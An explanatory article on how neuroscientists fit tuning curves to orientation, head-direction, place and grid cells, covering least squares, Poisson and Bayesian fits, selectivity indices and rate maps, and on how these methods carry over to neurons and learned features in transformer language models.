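# Fitting tuning curves to language model neurons: methods and lessons from systems neuroscience

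## What is a tuning curve, and what would one be for a language model?

A tuning curve is a graph of how strongly a nerve cell responds, on average, at each value of some measured quantity, such as the angle of a bar of light or an animal's position in a room. Neuroscientists have drawn such curves for more than sixty years, and Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, call them the standard tool for characterising a sensory cell. More recently, people who study large language models have fitted the same kind of curve to units inside them, using quantities such as the size of a number or the position of a word. Researchers had already used tuning curves to study artificial networks before language models existed. According to *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025), the first quantitative comparison between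 an artificial network and single brain cells found that the tuning curves of the network's hidden units matched those of neurons in the parietal cortex of macaques.

As an equation, the tuning curve is

f(x) = E[r | x]

where x is the measured variable, r is the response, and E[r | x] is the mean of r over all the occasions on which the variable had the value x. In a brain recording, r is usually the number of spikes (brief electrical pulses) that a cell emits in a fixed window of time, or that number divided by the length of the window, which gives a firing rate. What x is depends on the cell.

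Orientation cells were discovered first. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, recorded from the visual cortex of cats and, as *Wider Than the Sky* recounts, found cells that responded selectively to lines at particular angles. Here x is the angle of the line. Head-direction cells, which James Ranck discovered in rats in 1984, fire when the animal's head points in a particular direction. Taube, Muller and Ranck (1990), in *Head-direction cells recorded from the postsubiculum in freely moving rats*, measured them while rats wandered around a cylinder with a white card on its wall as the main landmark, and a video system tracked two coloured lights on the animal. The Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (2014) describes the discovery of the other two cell types, which respond to location. John O'Keefe found place cells in the rat hippocampus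 in 1971; each is active when the rat is at a certain place in a room. May-Britt and Edvard Moser found grid cells in the nearby entorhinal cortex in 2005; each is active at many places, which together form a hexagonal grid. For both types, x is a pair of coordinates, so the "curve" is a map.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. Each layer takes its input from that vector and adds its output back to it. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and then a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately.

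An MLP neuron is one coordinate of the hidden layer inside that block. The block's input is h, a normalised copy of the residual stream vector. In the older design, the neuron's pre-activation is w_in · h, the dot product of its input weights with h. A nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, turns the pre-activation into the activation. The model then multiplies the neuron's output weight vector by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

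Recent models such as Llama and Gemma use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, give the formula for the common SwiGLU version:

activation = Swish(w_gate · h) × (w_in · h)

Swish(z), also known as SiLU, is z / (1 + e^(−z)). It is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* (2025) defines a neuron's activation as the same product.

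The gate matters for curve fitting partly because a gated neuron has two pre-activations, which may depend on x quite differently. Suppose both depend on a number n, with the gate's input equal to n and the other input equal to 10 − n. The activation is then roughly n(10 − n), a hump centred on 5, although neither input has a peak. If a ReLU neuron's pre-activation is linear in n, its activation cannot rise and then fall.

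Unlike a firing rate, a gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative. Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of both w_in and the output weights leaves the neuron's effect on the residual stream unchanged. But the flip turns the tuning curve upside down, so whether such a neuron has a peak or a trough at 20 is partly arbitrary.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they activate for several apparently unrelated things. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles, argues that researchers must break activations down into pieces they can understand independently. The usual way is to train a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. A sparse autoencoder does this for one set of activations, a transcoder for the input-output map of an MLP layer, and a crosscoder typically for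 several layers at once. Each direction on the list is a learned feature with its own activation at every token, so it can have a tuning curve too.

For a language model, r is the activation of a chosen unit at a chosen token, and x is a measurable property of the text. For example, in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) recorded MLP neurons in 17 models, with the value of a number as x. Other work labels neurons in words. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which GPT-4 wrote explanations for neurons of the much smaller GPT-2, such as "this neuron activates for military related words". Such a label describes roughly when a neuron is active, while a tuning curve gives its activation at specific values, such as 17 and 18, so the curve's error can be measured.

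### What the average leaves out

A mean hides the scatter around it. The law of total variance gives the exact bookkeeping:

Var(r) = Var(E[r | x]) + E[Var(r | x)]

The first term on the right is the variance of the curve across values of x. The second is the variance of individual responses around the curve, averaged over x.

Suppose a researcher puts four numbers at the end of four sentence openings and records one neuron's activation at each number. The figures are invented.

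| Number | "The price in dollars is" | "Her age is" | "The wait in minutes is" | "Turn to page" | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 40 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The row means, 3, 7, 5 and 1, are the tuning curve, which peaks at 20. Their mean is 4, so the variance of the curve is (1 + 9 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. The row variances average (0.5 + 4.5 + 2 + 1)/4 = 2. The variance of the curve and the average row variance add up to 7, which is the variance of all sixteen activations around their mean of 4.

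So the number accounts for 5/7 of the variance, about 71%. No function of the number alone, such as a Gaussian or a sum of cosines, can explain more on these sixteen values. But a function fitted only to the four means could pass through all of them and get a perfect score, even though 2/7 of the variance in the sixteen values would remain unexplained. A reader has to check which of the two scores a paper reports.

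The split also depends on the choice of sentences. If the researcher had used only the price sentence, the curve would have been 4, 10, 7, 2, with no scatter, and the number would have accounted for 100% of the variance. With only the page sentence, the same neuron would have given 2, 4, 3, 0, again with no scatter. A tuning curve describes a neuron together with a set of inputs, and a narrow set of inputs can make almost any curve look exact.

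In a brain, narrowing the inputs would not remove the scatter. *Cortical state contributions to neuronal response variability in the early visual cortex* analysed the responses of 154 neurons in anaesthetised cats to repeated showings of the same short films. It used a ratio that is higher when single trials resemble the average less, which was 0.31 for one example cell and 0.87 for another. Some of this scatter is noise in the cell, and some comes from variables that nobody measured. Those variables can also change the curve itself. The studies that *Unsupervised approach to decomposing neural tuning variability* reviews found that tuning curves change in height and width and shift their peaks, and that the influences include contrast, recent stimuli, movement and brain state.

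Separating the noise from the unmeasured variables is hard. Aghamohammadi, Chandrasekaran and Engel (2025), in *A doubly stochastic renewal framework for partitioning spiking variability*, use the same law but condition on the cell's momentary firing rate λ instead of the stimulus. With N for the spike count,

Var(N) = Var(E[N | λ]) + E[Var(N | λ)]

The last term now includes only how irregular the spiking is at a given rate. Changes in the rate go into the other term, whether they come from the stimulus or from the animal's state. The traditional method averages over repeated trials and treats the average as the rate on every trial, so it counts all trial-to-trial variation as irregular spiking. Nobody observes λ directly, so Aghamohammadi and colleagues have to assume that it changes smoothly and that spikes follow a particular kind of random process.

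Noise also means that a good model may explain only a small share of the total variance in a neuron's spike counts. *The Representation of Prediction Error in Auditory Cortex* divides this variance into a noise part, which no model based on the stimulus could capture, and an explainable part, and judges its model only against the explainable part.

A transformer computes the same activation every time it is given the same prompt, apart from tiny rounding differences. (The randomness in a chatbot's replies enters later, when the software picks the next token.) All of E[Var(r | x)] therefore comes from the rest of the text, which for the usual left-to-right model means the text before the token. If a tuning curve over numbers explains 30% of a neuron's variance, the other 70% depends on features of the text that the researcher left out of x.

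### What a curve can support

People use tuning curves to support three claims, which need different evidence. The most modest is that the curve summarises the responses already recorded, which is hard to get wrong except through an arithmetic mistake.

A stronger claim is that the curve predicts responses to new inputs. Testing this requires held-out data, which played no part in choosing the unit or fitting its curve. In each of their 17 models, Wu and colleagues found a number-tuned neuron whose curve predicted held-out responses, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.98. They also tested whether a neuron kept its curve when numbers were written as words ("seventeen" instead of "17"). For neurons with bell-shaped curves in the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, the two curves correlated at 0.59 to 0.70, but the correlation was 0.30 to 0.51 even for random neurons in the same models. Neurons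 selective for a concept, such as Paris, did worse on new data. Their d′ (the gap between mean responses with and without the concept, in standard deviations) was about 6 on the data used to pick them and about 2 on new data. For several concepts, d′ on new data was lower than for made-up concepts.

The strongest claim is that the curve shows what the unit's activity contributes to the rest of the network. Prediction does not establish this. When Wu and colleagues clamped the most concept-selective single neurons to a fixed activation, the model's output got worse, but the concept did not appear in it. Adding a direction that spanned many neurons did make the concept appear. This test covered only concept neurons, so the role of the number neurons remains open.

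Butts and Goldman show that even a perfectly known tuning curve doesn't determine which stimuli a cell encodes best, because that also depends on how much its responses scatter around the curve. Neuroscientists commonly name a cell after the stimulus at the peak of its curve, which suggests that the cell's role is to signal that stimulus. But the curve is flat near the peak, so small changes in the stimulus hardly alter the response there. For a typical bell-shaped curve centered on 0°, with little noise, Butts and Goldman calculated that the cell carried the most information about stimuli at ±37°, close to where the curve is steepest. With four times the noise, the best-encoded stimulus moved to the peak. They include unmeasured aspects of the stimulus among the causes of scatter, so the point should also apply to a transformer with no internal noise, where differences in the surrounding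 text can scatter a neuron's responses.

### Recording from a brain and from a model

Neurons are much easier to record in a language model than in a brain. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher on artificial networks, lists the advantages of working on a model. A neuroscientist can record only a limited number of cells and has limited control over which ones. In a model, one can record every neuron on millions of inputs, without recording noise or synaptic fatigue, and return to the same neurons the next day. But a search through so many neurons will turn up some clean-looking tuning curves by chance.

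Researchers also have more control over the inputs to a language model, though the advantage is not always large. Hubel and Wiesel could choose the angle of the bar, but a rat in a place-cell experiment goes where it likes and may rarely visit a corner. With a language model, a researcher can write a prompt containing any chosen number, such as 87. Sampling ordinary text instead gives uneven coverage, as in the rat experiment, because some numbers appear far more often than others.

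A language model's weights have no real counterpart in neuroscience. Even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would not give the strength of each connection or show which connections excite and which inhibit, whereas a model's weights can be read directly. Gerstner and Schütze used them to classify the neurons of 12 models without running any prompts, by comparing the direction each neuron detects with the direction it adds to the residual stream. In the early-middle layers, many neurons strengthen what they detect, while neurons in later layers tend more towards removing it. A tuning curve can't show this, because it describes how strongly a neuron activates but not what the neuron then adds to the residual stream.

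Intervening is also far easier in a language model than in a brain. Neuroscientists can use optogenetics to silence cells or make them fire with light. In a model, researchers can do the same with a line or two of code. They can ablate a unit, removing its contribution to see what changes. They can also use activation patching to replace the unit's activation with its value on another input, or with the value a fitted curve predicts. Patching in the predicted value lets them test the curve inside the working model.

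Finally, researchers can all study the same artificial neuron. In animal experiments, a second laboratory cannot record from the cell the first one studied, because the electrodes come out and the animals die. The essay contrasts this with unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. The unit detects cars, and anyone can download the network and check this.

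## How are orientation tuning curves fitted?

Fitting is easiest to see with orientation cells, because x is a single angle that the experimenter chooses. The usual stimulus is a drifting grating, a pattern of light and dark stripes that moves at right angles to the stripes. Ringach, Shapley and Hawken (2002), in *Orientation Selectivity in Macaque V1*, recorded 308 cells this way in the primary visual cortex of anaesthetised monkeys. They used the best stripe width and drift rate for each cell, showed gratings at angles 15° or 20° apart, and averaged the firing rate over four seconds at each angle. Other laboratories show each grating several times and average over the repeats.

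Stripes of any orientation can drift in two opposite directions. Vertical stripes, for example, can drift left or right. Orientation therefore repeats after 180° and direction after 360°. To study orientation alone, researchers average the responses to the two opposite directions. The rates below, in spikes per second, are invented averages of this kind for one cell.

| Orientation | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° | 112.5° | 135° | 157.5° |
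|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response | 4 | 10 | 16 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

### The usual functional forms

The most common choice is a Gaussian, or bell curve, wrapped around the circle of angles:

R(θ) = C + Rp · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the smaller angle between the orientation θ and the preferred orientation θpref, so orientations of 170° and 10° are 20° apart and d never exceeds 90°. C is the baseline, the response at orientations far from the preferred one. Rp is the height of the peak above that baseline, and σ sets the peak's width.

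A least-squares fit chooses the parameters that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the data. For the eight responses above, it gives C = 2.0, Rp = 13.8, θpref = 45° and σ = 22°, and the curve passes within 0.3 spikes per second of every point.

Papers usually report the width as the half-width at half-height, which is how far the angle must move from θpref before the part of the response above baseline falls by half. Setting the exponential to one half gives

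exp(−d² / 2σ²) = 1/2
d² = 2σ² ln 2
d = σ√(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18σ

For the example cell that is about 26°.

Many cells also prefer one direction of motion. Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014), in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, describe these with a double Gaussian, which has a second bump on the opposite side of the circle:

R(θ) = C + Rp · exp(−d₁² / 2σ²) + Rn · exp(−d₂² / 2σ²)

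Now θ runs over 360°. d₁ is the distance from the preferred direction, and d₂ is the distance from the opposite, or "null", direction. The two bumps have the same width. If Rn equals Rp, the cell is tuned to orientation but not to direction, and if Rn is zero, the curve has a single bump.

The von Mises function is a bell curve built from a cosine, so it needs no wrapping. For orientation it is

R(θ) = R₀ + Rp · exp(k[cos(2(θ − θpref)) − 1])

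R₀ is the baseline, and Rp and θpref mean what they did before. A larger k gives a narrower curve, and the curve's half-width at half-height is ½ arccos(1 − (ln 2)/k). Close to the peak, cos(2x) − 1 is about −2x² with x in radians, so the function is close to a Gaussian with k = 1/(4σ²). *Sensory experience modifies feature map relationships in visual cortex* fitted this form to responses at 16 directions, with opposite directions averaged, and the median r² across cells was 0.93.

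The von Mises function fits the example cell as well as the Gaussian does. The best k is about 1.8, and the half-width is again 26°, but the baseline is 1.4 instead of 2.0. Real responses are noisier, which often makes it hard to tell which functional form is right. *Model-Free Estimation of Tuning Curves and Their Attentional Modulation* (Helmer, Kozyrev and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with recordings from monkeys.

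### Squared error and spike counts

Cronin, Stevenson and colleagues (2010) point out in *Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling and Markov Chain Monte Carlo Sampling for Tuning-Curve Analysis* that least-squares fitting is equivalent to assuming Gaussian noise, which describes spike counts poorly. Plain least squares also assumes the same amount of noise at every angle. Spike counts are whole numbers that cannot fall below zero, and they vary more when the cell fires more.

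The standard alternative is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of counting n spikes when μ are expected:

P(n) = μⁿ e^(−μ) / n!

Here μ is the height of the tuning curve multiplied by the length of the counting window. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. To fit a curve, a researcher looks for the parameters under which the recorded counts are most probable, which means maximising the sum of n ln μ − μ over all trials. At the maximum, for each parameter p,

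Σ [(n − μ)/μ] · ∂μ/∂p = 0

The least-squares condition is the same, except that n − μ is not divided by μ. In the Poisson fit, dividing by μ reduces the influence of misses where the cell fires a lot. With a one-second window, the example cell's expected count is 16 at the peak, with a standard deviation of 4, and 2 on the far side, with a standard deviation of 1.4. A miss of 4 spikes is therefore one standard deviation at the peak and nearly three on the far side. Least squares penalises both equally, so ordinary noise at the peak affects the fitted curve too much.

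How much the choice of noise model matters depends on the data. In a simulated example from Cronin and colleagues, both approaches recovered the true curve well, but the Poisson-based method had narrower error bounds. The simulated spikes followed a Poisson distribution, so that method's noise model was correct.

Some researchers still use least squares but transform the data first. *Defining the V5/MT neuronal pool for perceptual decisions* fitted Gaussians to the square roots of firing rates in a motion-sensitive area of cortex. If the variance of a count is proportional to its mean, the variance of its square root is roughly constant, as least squares assumes.

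Spike counts from real cells usually vary more than Poisson counts would. The Fano factor, the variance of a count divided by its mean, is 1 for a Poisson distribution, but *Stochastic sampling provides a unifying account of visual working memory limits* gives a typical range of 1.5 to 3 for visual cortex. *Inferring Neural Activity Changes under Recording Uncertainty with Transformers and Variational Inference* (2026) attributes such extra variance to changes in a cell's excitability, which can also make counts in neighbouring time intervals rise and fall together. If the Fano factor is the same at every angle, the Poisson fit still weights the angles correctly and gives a reasonable best curve, but its error bars are too narrow by a factor equal to the square root of the Fano factor, or about 1.2 to 1.7 for that range. *Models of Neuronal Stimulus-Response Functions* describes a common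 remedy, the negative binomial distribution, which allows the variance to exceed the mean.

The argument for a Poisson likelihood applies to counts. For continuous measurements, such as the fluorescence of a cell under a microscope, Cronin and colleagues suggest a Gaussian noise model. A transformer's activations are also continuous, and some are negative, so the Poisson argument does not apply to them.

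### Measuring selectivity without a fit

Often a researcher only wants to know how strongly a cell is tuned. The simplest measure, the orientation selectivity index (OSI), compares the response at the best orientation with the response at right angles to it:

OSI = (Rpref − Rorth) / (Rpref + Rorth)

The example cell gives (16 − 2)/(16 + 2) = 0.78. It uses two of the eight responses and ignores the other six.

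The second index uses all of them. Treat each response as an arrow whose length is the firing rate and whose direction is twice the orientation. Doubling the angle puts orientations that are 90° apart on opposite sides of the circle, so that they cancel, and it makes 0° and 180° coincide, as they should. The index is the length of the summed arrow divided by the sum of the lengths:

L = |Σ R · exp(2iθ)| / Σ R

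In the example, the 4 at 0° and the 4 at 90° cancel. So do the sideways parts of the other arrows. What remains points along 90° and has length

16 + 2(10 × 0.707) − 2 − 2(2 × 0.707) = 25.3

The responses sum to 50, so L = 25.3/50 = 0.51. Halving the arrow's direction gives a preferred orientation of 45°.

L is lower than the OSI because it reaches 1 only if the cell responds to a single orientation. It therefore depends on both the width of the peak and the difference between peak and trough. Papers often report 1 − L, called the circular variance. Ringach and colleagues also express L as B/(2A), where A and B come from fitting the cosine A + B cos(2(θ − θpref)) to the responses. Here A, the mean response, is 6.25 and B is 6.33, so L is again 0.51.

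Width and L can differ considerably as measures of selectivity in real cells. Ringach and colleagues measured each curve's half-width at about 71% of its maximum and found pairs of cells with similar widths but quite different circular variances. In each pair, the curves had similar shapes near the peak, but one cell kept firing at orientations far from its preferred one.

Both indices also depend on whether researchers subtract background firing. Mazurek and colleagues subtract the cell's response to a blank screen, while Ringach and colleagues leave it in. If the example cell fires 2 spikes per second at a blank screen, subtracting that rate raises the OSI from 0.78 to 1 and L from 0.51 to 0.74. Some papers, including that of Mazurek and colleagues, also report an orientation index (OI), which divides by Rpref alone and would be 0.88 for the example cell before any subtraction. Readers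 therefore need to check the formula and the treatment of background firing before comparing values from different papers.

### How noise inflates the indices

Mazurek and colleagues simulated a cell with no orientation tuning, adding random noise of 5 spikes per second to each of ten trials. The cell's true OI was 0, but its measured OI was 0.58, equivalent to an OSI of 0.41. This happens because researchers take the largest measured response as Rpref, so noise that raised that response counts as tuning.

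They then simulated 21 cells whose true OI ranged from 0 to 1, with 100 noisy tuning curves for each. For the untuned cell, the measured OI ranged up to about 0.5, while L stayed close to zero. Experimenters have to infer a cell's true OI from a measurement. A measured OI of 0 was compatible with a true OI as high as 0.5, whereas a measured L of 0 was compatible only with a true OI below about 0.3.

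The difference affects how many cells a study needs. To detect a rise in average OI from 0.5 to 0.6 with 95% confidence, Mazurek and colleagues needed 16 cells per group when they measured OI and 9 when they measured L. Under a noisier model of the recording, they needed 100 and 43.

L is also biased, though less so. A length cannot be negative, so any unevenness across angles, even from noise alone, makes it greater than zero. An average L above zero therefore doesn't show that a cell is tuned. Mazurek and colleagues instead compute the summed arrow separately for each trial, without dividing by the total response. For an untuned cell, these arrows point in random directions and tend to cancel, so their average should be near the origin. They test whether the average differs from the origin using Hotelling's T² test, a two-dimensional version of the t-test. In 200,000 simulations of an untuned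 cell, the test produced false positives at the expected rate. It does not guard against false tuning from picking the best of many cells or from slow drift during a recording.

### When the fitted parameters stop meaning anything

An index cannot tell a researcher whether a cell's preferred angle has moved or its peak has narrowed. That takes a fit, and fits fail in ways that are easy to miss. Mazurek and colleagues show three failures of unconstrained least squares on simulated cells:

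- The curve shrinks to a very narrow spike that matches two points almost exactly and ignores the shape of the rest.
- The peak rises far above any recorded response, while the bump at the null direction becomes negative.
- The curve passes sensibly through the data, but only by combining a large negative baseline with two huge bumps, so none of the parameters has a physical meaning.

To address this, they restrict the search. σ must be at least half the step between tested angles, the baseline must stay within the range set by the largest response, and each bump's height must be between zero and three times that response. They also start the search from five different widths and keep the best fit. They describe these rules as ad hoc.

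In the simulations, even well-behaved fits gave large errors in the preferred angle, θpref, when the true OI was small. For cells with strong orientation tuning but only a slight direction preference, noise obscured which of the two opposite directions was preferred. Mazurek and colleagues therefore report a preferred angle or width only for cells that pass Hotelling's test. For those cells, they found that steps of 22.5° with six to eight trials gave fairly good fits.

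*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* compared the preferred orientations of mouse neurons with those of an artificial network trained to predict the neurons' responses. The two agreed more closely for more selective neurons. The median difference was 4° among the 11% of neurons with a selectivity index above 0.5 in the network, and 7° among the 43% with an index above 0.3.

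Researchers can estimate the uncertainty of a fit with the bootstrap. They draw trials at random from the recorded ones, allowing repeats, refit the curve, and repeat the process many times. The spread of the refitted parameters serves as an error bar. But every refit uses the same constraints and starting values, so the spread partly reflects the fitting program.

### A distribution in place of a best fit

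Dropping weakly tuned cells can exclude cells that later become strongly tuned. For example, a cell may have no clear preference in a young animal and strongly prefer upward motion a few hours later. A researcher would want to distinguish this cell from one that first preferred downward motion and then reversed, but can't if the study leaves out the first cell because its rule is to report nothing for the weakly tuned state.

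Bayesian estimation avoids this by keeping every curve that is compatible with the data, weighted by how well it accounts for them. The result is a probability distribution over the parameters, called the posterior:

P(parameters | data) ∝ P(data | parameters) × P(parameters)

The first factor on the right is the likelihood, which comes from a tuning function and a noise model such as the Poisson. The second is the prior, which describes what the researcher assumed before seeing the data. With a flat prior, the peak of the posterior is the ordinary maximum-likelihood fit. The full posterior also shows whether the distribution is wide, lopsided or split into two peaks.

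Cronin and colleagues described this approach for tuning curves in 2010. Checking every combination of five parameters at 100 values each would have taken ten billion calculations per cell, so they sampled instead. Their program takes a random walk through the possible parameter values. It always accepts a step to a more probable set and only sometimes accepts a step to a less probable one, so it visits each region in proportion to its probability. In simulations of orientation-tuned cells, the median of the posterior was more accurate than the maximum-likelihood fit when trials were few, and the difference disappeared after about 40 trials.

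They also used the posterior to test whether a cell is tuned at all. They compared a model whose tuning curve has a bump with one whose curve is flat, by calculating how probable the data are under each model, averaged over all its parameter values. The averaging penalises the more flexible model, because many of the curves it allows fit the data badly.

Wu and Van Hooser (2025), in *Bayesian estimation of orientation and direction tuning captures parameter uncertainty*, use the brute-force method that was too slow in 2010. They compute the probability of the data at about 230 million combinations of the double Gaussian's five parameters, which takes under a minute per cell on a laptop with a graphics processor. To get the distribution of one parameter, they add up the probabilities over all values of the others.

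One noise model is Gaussian, with a standard deviation that grows with the mean response m as Cn + K·m^S. The constants Cn, K and S are estimated from all the cells in a data set together. S was 0.49 for electrode recordings from 471 ferret neurons, very close to the 0.5 expected from a Poisson process, and 1.14 for one set of ferret imaging data.

Wu and Van Hooser first compared two simulated cells, each with five noisy samples at 36 angles. The strongly tuned cell had a peak 10 spikes per second above baseline, and its posterior was narrow and centred near the true values. The weakly tuned cell had a peak only 1 spike per second above baseline. Its most probable OI, 0.30, was close to the true 0.33, but the distribution was too broad to establish whether the cell was tuned at all. The distribution for its preferred angle was also broad. A least-squares fit would have returned a single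 preferred angle for this cell without showing how uncertain that estimate was.

In further simulations, the baseline and peak height remained well determined as orientation tuning weakened, but the posteriors for preferred angle and width became almost uniform over the allowed values. When a cell responded equally to opposite directions, the posterior for the preferred direction correctly had two peaks 180° apart.

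They also checked whether the method's uncertainty estimates were accurate. If so, the true value should lie in the middle half of the posterior about half the time. This was the case when the responses determined a parameter well, but when they did not, the true value fell in that range somewhat less often. The method was thus slightly overconfident for weakly tuned cells, which are the main reason for using it. Most of these tests generated data from the same double Gaussian that the method assumes, though the method also recovered preferred angles from von Mises curves when the peak was high enough.

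Wu and Van Hooser reanalysed real data from 262 cells in the visual cortex of young ferrets, recorded before and after the animals watched moving patterns for several hours. In three example cells, the posteriors showed that one cell's preferred direction reversed, another's direction preference grew stronger, and a third developed a preference after previously responding about equally to two opposite directions. Across all the cells, the preferred angles mostly agreed with those from bootstrapped least squares, though a few differed by 180°.

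The two methods gave different widths. The experiment had tested directions 45° apart, so the least-squares program could not return a σ below 22.5°, and for many cells it returned exactly that. The most probable values from the Bayesian method were spread over a wider range, which shows that the constraint had determined many of the least-squares widths. We can't tell whether the Bayesian widths are accurate, because the cells' true widths are unknown and a bump much narrower than the gap between tested directions can fall almost entirely between them.

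## How are place cells and grid cells identified and fitted?

A rat in a place-cell experiment moves freely, so it may cross the middle of the floor fifty times and enter one corner only once. Even a cell whose firing doesn't depend on position will then fire most of its spikes in the middle. To correct for this, researchers divide the number of spikes at each position by the time the animal spent there, which gives a rate map without assuming a functional form. They then look in the map for place fields, which are regions where the cell fires well above its usual rate, or for the repeating pattern of a grid cell.

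### Building a rate map

Grieves (2023), in *Estimating neuronal firing density*, describes the oldest and most widely used method. The researcher divides the floor into square bins and calculates

rate in bin i = spikes in bin i / seconds spent in bin i

Most laboratories also smooth the map, replacing each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. They usually smooth the spike counts and the times separately, then divide the counts by the times. *Impaired spatial coding and neuronal hyperactivity in the medial entorhinal cortex*, for example, describes a 64 × 64 map smoothed this way using a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3.2 bins.

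The order of smoothing and dividing matters where the animal spent little time. Suppose three neighbouring bins contain 0, 2 and 0 spikes, and the animal spent 2, 0.2 and 2 seconds in them. The raw rates are 0, 10 and 0 spikes per second, which average 3.3. Pooling the spikes and the seconds before dividing gives 2/4.2, or about 0.5, because the middle bin contributes only 0.2 of the 4.2 seconds. But smoothing before dividing can assign a rate to a bin the animal never entered, so some researchers blank those bins afterwards.

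To find out how much smoothing is best, Grieves simulated rats wandering around a 1.2-metre square box, with 256 place cells at each of three field sizes. Grieves knew the true firing probabilities and could therefore measure the error of every map. Small bins with little smoothing gave sparse, speckled maps, and very large bins or heavy smoothing blurred the fields away. Bins of 20 to 30 mm worked well with smoothing, but they had to be about 80 mm wide without it. Larger fields needed larger bins and more smoothing, while longer recordings generally needed smaller bins and less smoothing.

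Smoothing also widens the fields that researchers measure on the map and lowers their peaks. If a field is a Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the animal covers the floor evenly, smoothing with a Gaussian of standard deviation s gives a field of standard deviation √(σ² + s²) and multiplies its peak by σ²/(σ² + s²). With s = 5 cm, a field with σ = 10 cm widens to 11.2 cm and loses a fifth of its height, while a field with σ = 5 cm widens to 7.1 cm and loses half.

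Adaptive smoothing uses more smoothing where there are fewer data. In the version that *A novel somatosensory spatial navigation system outside the hippocampal formation* describes, a circle expands around each bin until its radius γ, measured in bins, satisfies

γ ≥ α / (n√s)

Here n is the number of position samples inside the circle, s is now the number of spikes inside it, and α is a constant, set to 10,000. With 50 position samples per second, a circle with a radius of two bins is large enough if it contains 25 spikes and 1,000 samples, which is 20 seconds of data. The rate is then 25/20, or 1.25 spikes per second. In Grieves's simulations, adaptive methods handled poorly sampled floors better than the other methods did.

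A researcher who wants parameters can fit a two-dimensional Gaussian:

λ(x, y) = C + A · exp(−[(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)²] / 2σ²)

C is the background rate, A is the height of the field above that rate, and (x₀, y₀) is the field's centre. The Poisson likelihood is the same as for orientation, with μ equal to λ times the time spent in the bin. Grieves notes that researchers often model fields this way, although the spikes in real fields are rarely normally distributed.

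### Spatial information

Most rodent studies don't fit the Gaussian to decide whether a cell is a place cell. They reduce the rate map to a single number, the spatial information, which William Skaggs and colleagues introduced in the 1990s:

I = Σ p_i (λ_i/λ) log₂(λ_i/λ)

p_i is the fraction of time the animal spent in bin i, λ_i is the cell's rate there, and λ is its overall mean rate. Bins with a rate of zero contribute nothing. The unit is bits per spike, and the number measures how far one spike, on average, narrows down the animal's position.

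Take four bins that the animal visits equally, so that every p_i is 0.25. If the rates are 8, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 2 and the active bin has a ratio of 4:

I = 0.25 × 4 × log₂ 4 = 2 bits per spike

Any spike identifies one bin out of four, which takes two yes-or-no questions. If the rates are 5, 1, 1 and 1, the mean is again 2, but the ratios are 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5:

I = 0.25 × 2.5 × log₂ 2.5 + 3 × 0.25 × 0.5 × log₂ 0.5 = 0.83 − 0.38 ≈ 0.45 bits per spike

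For M equally visited bins, the index ranges from zero, when the cell fires evenly across them, to log₂ M, when all its spikes fall in one bin (*Organizing space through saccades and fixations between primate posterior parietal cortex*). The first cell therefore has the highest possible index for four bins.

The index depends only on the ratios of the rates, so doubling a cell's firing rate everywhere doubles its bits per second but leaves its bits per spike unchanged. Background firing changes the ratios and can lower the index a lot. Adding 2 spikes per second to every bin of the first cell gives rates of 10, 2, 2 and 2. The ratios become 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the index falls from 2 bits to 0.45, although the field is as narrow as before and rises as far above the background.

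The formula also requires non-negative rates. A gated neuron in a language model can have negative activations, for which the logarithm is undefined, so the index does not apply directly.

### Few spikes and the shuffle

A cell whose firing doesn't depend on position can still have a high index if it fires rarely. With the same four bins, a single spike gives an index of 2 bits, the maximum, whichever bin it falls in. Two random spikes land in the same bin a quarter of the time, giving 2 bits, and in different bins the rest of the time, giving 1 bit, so the average index is 1.25 bits.

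An untuned cell that fires many spikes has an average score of about (M − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits, where M is the number of bins and N is the number of spikes. With 100 spikes in four bins, the average is only 0.02 bits. But real maps have hundreds of bins, and an untuned cell with 1,000 spikes spread over 400 bins averages about 0.3 bits before any smoothing.

Sheintuch, Rubin and Ziv (2022), in *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity*, examined this bias in calcium recordings, which track a cell's activity through changes in fluorescence. They recorded nine mice running along tracks for 20 minutes at a time. On average, a place cell was active in only 27 of the 50-millisecond time bins in a session. The average information estimate fell as the researchers included more of each recording, but it should have stayed the same if it measured a property of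 the cells. One cell without significant tuning had a higher information estimate than a more active cell that was clearly tuned.

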